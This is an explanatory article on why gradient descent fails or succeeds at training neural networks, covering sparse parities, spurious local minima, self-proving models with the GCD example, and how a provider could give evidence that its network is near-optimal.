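Suppose a single ReLU receives five inputs, each +1 or −1, and the label is the product of the first two. All weights start at 1, and training tries to increase the average of the label times the output. One gradient step, averaged over all possible inputs, increases each of the first two weights by 3/16 of the step size and reduces each of the other three by 1/16 of the step size. The step therefore reveals the two inputs that determine the label, although a single ReLU can't compute their parity.

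The gradient becomes much smaller with more inputs. For 101 inputs and a parity of four, the gradient for a relevant weight is about 0.0004, and the algorithm needs about 3 million examples just to reduce the sampling error to that size. For a parity of 20, the gradient is about 3 × 10^−12, and the algorithm needs about 5 × 10^22 examples.

The provider's class contains parities, because k hidden ReLUs can compute a parity of k bits. If a client's labels are a parity of 20 bits, with 1% of the labels flipped at random, the best network has a loss of 1%. Gradient descent from ordinary starting weights would almost certainly still have a loss of 50% when the provider ran out of time. No known efficient algorithm would do better, since Gaussian elimination learns parities only when the labels have no noise.

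During training, the loss stays near that of random guessing for a long time and then, if training succeeds, drops suddenly. For a simplified architecture that multiplies k weighted sums, Barak and colleagues prove that training spends almost all its time with an error of at least 49%. A provider can't tell from a flat loss curve whether the labels are random or the network is about to learn.

The weights can show progress before the loss falls. Barak and colleagues tracked the largest change in any weight since the start of training. This change grew steadily on parity data while the loss was still flat, and it behaved differently when they trained on pure noise. The method helps only when training has enough examples to pick up the signal.

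Extra width helps only up to a point. On parities of three bits out of 40, widening the network shortened training at first, but the training time levelled off as the width kept growing. Restarting training doesn't help much. If gradient descent were guessing at random, some of the million runs in one experiment would have succeeded near the start of training, but none did.

Very wide networks whose weights barely move during training can only combine features fixed by their starting weights, and no small set of fixed features can express all sparse parities. For parities of five bits out of 100, the number of features multiplied by the squared size of the weights on them must be on the order of 75 million. The convergence theorems for such networks still guarantee a perfect fit to the training set, but that fit may be useless on new strings.

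Barak and colleagues also trained networks on a small fixed sample instead of drawing new examples at each step. Some networks memorized the sample, reaching zero training error, but did no better than chance on new strings. Much later in training, their test error fell too, an effect called grokking. Because the training error was zero both before and after this drop, the provider could not have used it to decide when to stop.

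### Where gradient descent gets stuck

Gradient descent can also stop at a local minimum. Safran and Shamir (2017), in *Spurious Local Minima are Common in Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks*, studied this with a "teacher" network that sums the outputs of k ReLUs whose weight vectors are perpendicular unit vectors. A "student" network of the same form has to reproduce the teacher's outputs on Gaussian inputs. The labels contain no noise, so some student matches the teacher exactly.

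For each size, Safran and Shamir ran gradient descent 1,000 times from random starting weights. They used exact formulas for the average error over all inputs, so sampling error did not affect the results. The table shows how often the student got stuck.

| ReLUs in the teacher | Student of the same size | Student with one extra ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 12.6% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 34.6% | 0.1% |
| 15 | 80.3% | 10.1% |
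| 19 | 93.4% | 49.1% |

When Safran and Shamir gave the student and teacher networks 20 ReLUs each, 94% of runs got stuck in bad local minima. They found none when the student had at least two more ReLUs than the teacher, but they tested only students with up to 20.

They also proved that these were real local minima and not just places where training was slow. At each stopping point, a computer program checked with exact arithmetic that the gradient was almost zero and that the error curved upwards in every direction. They then used these results to prove that a local minimum with an error above zero lies very close by.

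*Annihilation of Spurious Minima in Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (2022) explains why extra neurons help gradient descent. It proves that, for several infinite families of spurious minima, adding one or two neurons creates a direction in which the error decreases. This turns each minimum into a saddle point, which gradient descent can leave.

Even the students that got stuck approximated the teacher closely. For k = 20, their average squared error was about 0.066, while the variance of the teacher's outputs is about 6.8, so they still reproduced about 99% of the variation. A protocol with a generous tolerance would accept them. Restarts also help. If each run fails with probability 94%, at least one of 50 independent runs succeeds with probability 95%.

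A training run that gets stuck ends with a gradient close to zero and a loss above zero. Safran and Shamir could recognize this as a failure because they knew that a student network with zero loss existed. With noisy labels, training that has reached the best possible network ends the same way. A provider whose network stops at 15% error therefore can't tell from the gradient whether training got stuck or found the best network.

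Adding neurons creates extra work for the provider in a proper protocol. If it trains a network with 22 hidden units to match the best network with 20, it has to shrink the network to 20 units before handing it over.

### What theory guarantees for gradient descent

Suppose gradient descent trains a single neuron with output σ(w·x), where σ is an increasing function. The labels are the output of a target neuron, σ(v·x), plus noise that averages to zero. If w·x is larger than v·x, the trained neuron's output is too high on average, so the gradient step reduces w·x. If w·x is smaller, the step increases it. Each correction moves w towards v, so training is guaranteed not to get stuck at a point where the two neurons give different outputs.

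Frei, Cao and Gu turned this idea into a theorem in *Agnostic Learning of a Single Neuron with Gradient Descent* (2020). With noise of this kind, gradient descent reaches a squared error of opt + ε in polynomial time. If the labels can be wrong in any pattern, they may push w the wrong way, and the guarantee weakens to a constant multiple of opt for strictly increasing σ. A ReLU is flat for negative sums and gives no correction there, so its guarantee is only on the order of √opt. If opt is 1%, for example, this bound is 10% times a constant.

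For larger networks, the outcome depends on who designs them. *On the Power of Differentiable Learning versus PAC and SQ Learning* (Abbe, Kamath and colleagues, 2021) proves that stochastic gradient descent on a specially built network can imitate any efficient algorithm that learns from examples. The designer uses the weights as memory. If each step uses a single example, the gradient can contain that whole example, so the update can store it in the weights and carry out the next operation of the imitated algorithm. Such a network could run Gaussian elimination to learn a noise-free parity of 20 bits.

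The imitation requires precise gradients. If each gradient is a rough average over many examples, the individual examples cannot be recovered from it, and training can do no more than a statistical query algorithm.

Because of this theorem, if some efficient algorithm can solve a task, nobody can prove that gradient descent fails on that task for every architecture, unless the proof limits the precision of the gradients. Gradient descent in general has the same limits as efficient computation, so the cryptographic theorems cover these special networks too. The construction gives the provider no practical advantage, because the provider must already know an algorithm that solves the task to build the network, and it could run that algorithm directly.

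### Training a network to prove its answers

Gradient descent can train a network to act as an honest prover for a different kind of claim. In *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024) train a network, which they call a self-proving model, to answer a question and then prove to a verifier that this particular answer is correct. The verifier is a fixed program written by people, and it must be sound for every question.

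Verifiability measures the network's quality as the probability that it convinces the verifier on a random question. A network with high Verifiability must also be accurate. An exercise in *Self-Proving Models*, a lecture at MIT (Paradise, 2026), is to show that if the network fails to convince the verifier with probability ε and the verifier accepts a wrong answer with probability at most δ, then the network is correct with probability at least 1 − δ − ε.

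Amit and colleagues propose two training methods:

- Transcript Learning starts with records of conversations in which an honest prover convinced the verifier. The network learns to produce the prover's side of these conversations, one symbol at a time.
- Reinforcement Learning from Verifier Feedback has no such records. The network answers questions and attempts proofs, and training makes the attempts that the verifier accepted more likely.

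The second method, reinforcement learning, needs a network that already convinces the verifier occasionally. A network that succeeded once in a trillion attempts would almost never have a success to learn from. Amit and colleagues therefore suggest starting with Transcript Learning and then improving the network with reinforcement learning.

Amit and colleagues prove that Transcript Learning works with on the order of 1/ε² transcripts, where 1 − ε is the target Verifiability. The theorem assumes that the probability of reproducing an honest transcript is a concave function of the weights, which rules out bad local optima. They acknowledge that the assumption may not hold in practice, so the theorem doesn't show whether gradient descent gets stuck.

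The experiment uses the greatest common divisor (GCD) of two numbers. For 84 and 30, the answer is 6, and a proof consists of the coefficients −1 and 3, because −1 × 84 + 3 × 30 = 6. The verifier checks that 6 divides both numbers and that the equation holds. Every common divisor of 84 and 30 divides the left side of the equation, and therefore 6, so none can be larger than 6. The verifier would reject 12 because it doesn't divide 30, and 3 because no whole-number coefficients give 3.

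Amit and colleagues trained a transformer to produce both the answer and the proof. According to Papernotes' summary of the paper, *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, the transformer reached a Verifiability of 96% when the transcripts also included intermediate steps of the calculation.

An earlier experiment shows why a proof for each answer is useful. *Learning the greatest common divisor* (2023) trained transformers to output the GCD without a proof. With numbers written in base 10, one network was right on 84.7% of random pairs, but it had learned only 13 of the GCDs under 100. It recognized certain divisors from the last digits and gave the largest one it found. In base 31, accuracy was 61%, about the same as always answering 1. Someone who knows only the average accuracy can't tell which answers to trust, while the verifier would reject every wrong one.

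These methods have since spread well beyond arithmetic. The NeurIPS 2025 version of Amit and colleagues' paper reports that developers of large language models have widely adopted a variant of the second method, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Other researchers train the verifier as well. *Verify to Amplify* (2026) shows that a verifier trained only to copy a perfect verifier's past decisions can fail when the system it checks responds to its feedback.

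### Why a proven answer says nothing about the best network

*Neural Interactive Proofs* (Hammond and Adam-Day, 2024) distinguishes PAC verification, where the verifier has to judge whether a hypothesis is near-optimal, from self-proving models, which have to show that one output is correct. Showing that an output is correct requires a question with a checkable answer, but no comparison with other networks.

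A network that can prove some of its answers isn't necessarily close to the best network of its size, or vice versa. For example, a network that proves 60% of its answers may be much worse than another of the same size. Conversely, a network with a loss of 12% on data with 12% random label errors may be the best possible, although it can't prove any single prediction.

A provider might try to combine the two ideas by training a large model to take a data set and return a near-optimal network with a proof. Transcript Learning would need examples of successful proofs. These are easy to produce for the GCD, because Euclid's algorithm quickly finds the answer and the coefficients, but no efficient honest prover is available to produce them for near-optimal networks on arbitrary data.

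Amit and colleagues describe how to get around this for some problems by choosing the solution first and constructing the question from it. The provider could pick a random network and label inputs with it to create a data set with a known perfect solution, repeating this for as many training examples as it wanted. But the trained model would still have to find the hidden network in new data sets from the data alone, which the cryptographic theorems rule out for the hard families.

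### What a provider could measure

In the running example, the provider's network has a loss of 15%, and the client wants evidence that no network with 20 hidden units has a loss below 10%. The provider could run several experiments:

- It could train from many different starting weights. If 50 runs all end near 15%, bad luck in a single run is an unlikely explanation.
- It could train much wider networks. If these also stop near 15%, a shortage of neurons is probably not what prevents gradient descent from finding a better solution.
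- It could train for much longer, in case the loss is on a plateau before a sudden drop.
- It could keep the client's inputs but replace the labels with those of a random 20-unit network, then flip 12% of them. The best loss is now at most about 12%, so the provider can check whether its training procedure gets there.

If any of these experiments produces a network in the class with a loss well below 10%, the claim is false. If none does, the claim becomes more plausible for ordinary data. But these experiments only use gradient descent to search for better networks, and a failed search doesn't show that none exists. On the noisy parity of 20 bits, the best loss would be 1%, but all 50 runs would end near 50%, and wider networks and longer training would make no practical difference. The procedure might still pass the test with a random network's labels.

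Even a long series of successful tests can miss a failure. *Attention at Absolute Zero* (2026) describes small trained networks that answer questions about chains of statements by repeating the same calculation in a loop. One network was right on all 3,000 random tests when it could run until its output settled. In actual use, it had to answer after a fixed number of loops, and it failed on chains of four statements. The tests could not have found this problem because they ignored the number of loops, but a mathematical check of the network did. The same check proved that all 23 networks that had learned the task answer correctly on inputs of every size, under stated conditions. Such a proof, which doesn't compare the network with others, is possible because logic determines the right answers.

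The client can estimate a lower bound on opt if she can obtain a second, independent label for the same input from the same source and count how often the two labels disagree. Suppose an input has label 1 with probability p. Two labels then disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), and every classifier errs on this input with probability at least p(1 − p). The best possible loss is therefore at least half the disagreement rate.

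With 12% random label errors, two labels disagree on about 21% of inputs. If the client observes this rate on 18,445 inputs, she can be 97.5% confident that the true rate is at least 20%, and therefore that opt is at least 10%. This is what the provider needed to show, apart from the sampling error in the 15% figure, and it didn't require proving anything about other networks.

The method works only when random label errors account for most of the loss. If the labels follow a fixed rule that no 20-unit network can express, the two labels always agree. The bound is then zero, even if the best network in the class has a loss of 12%.
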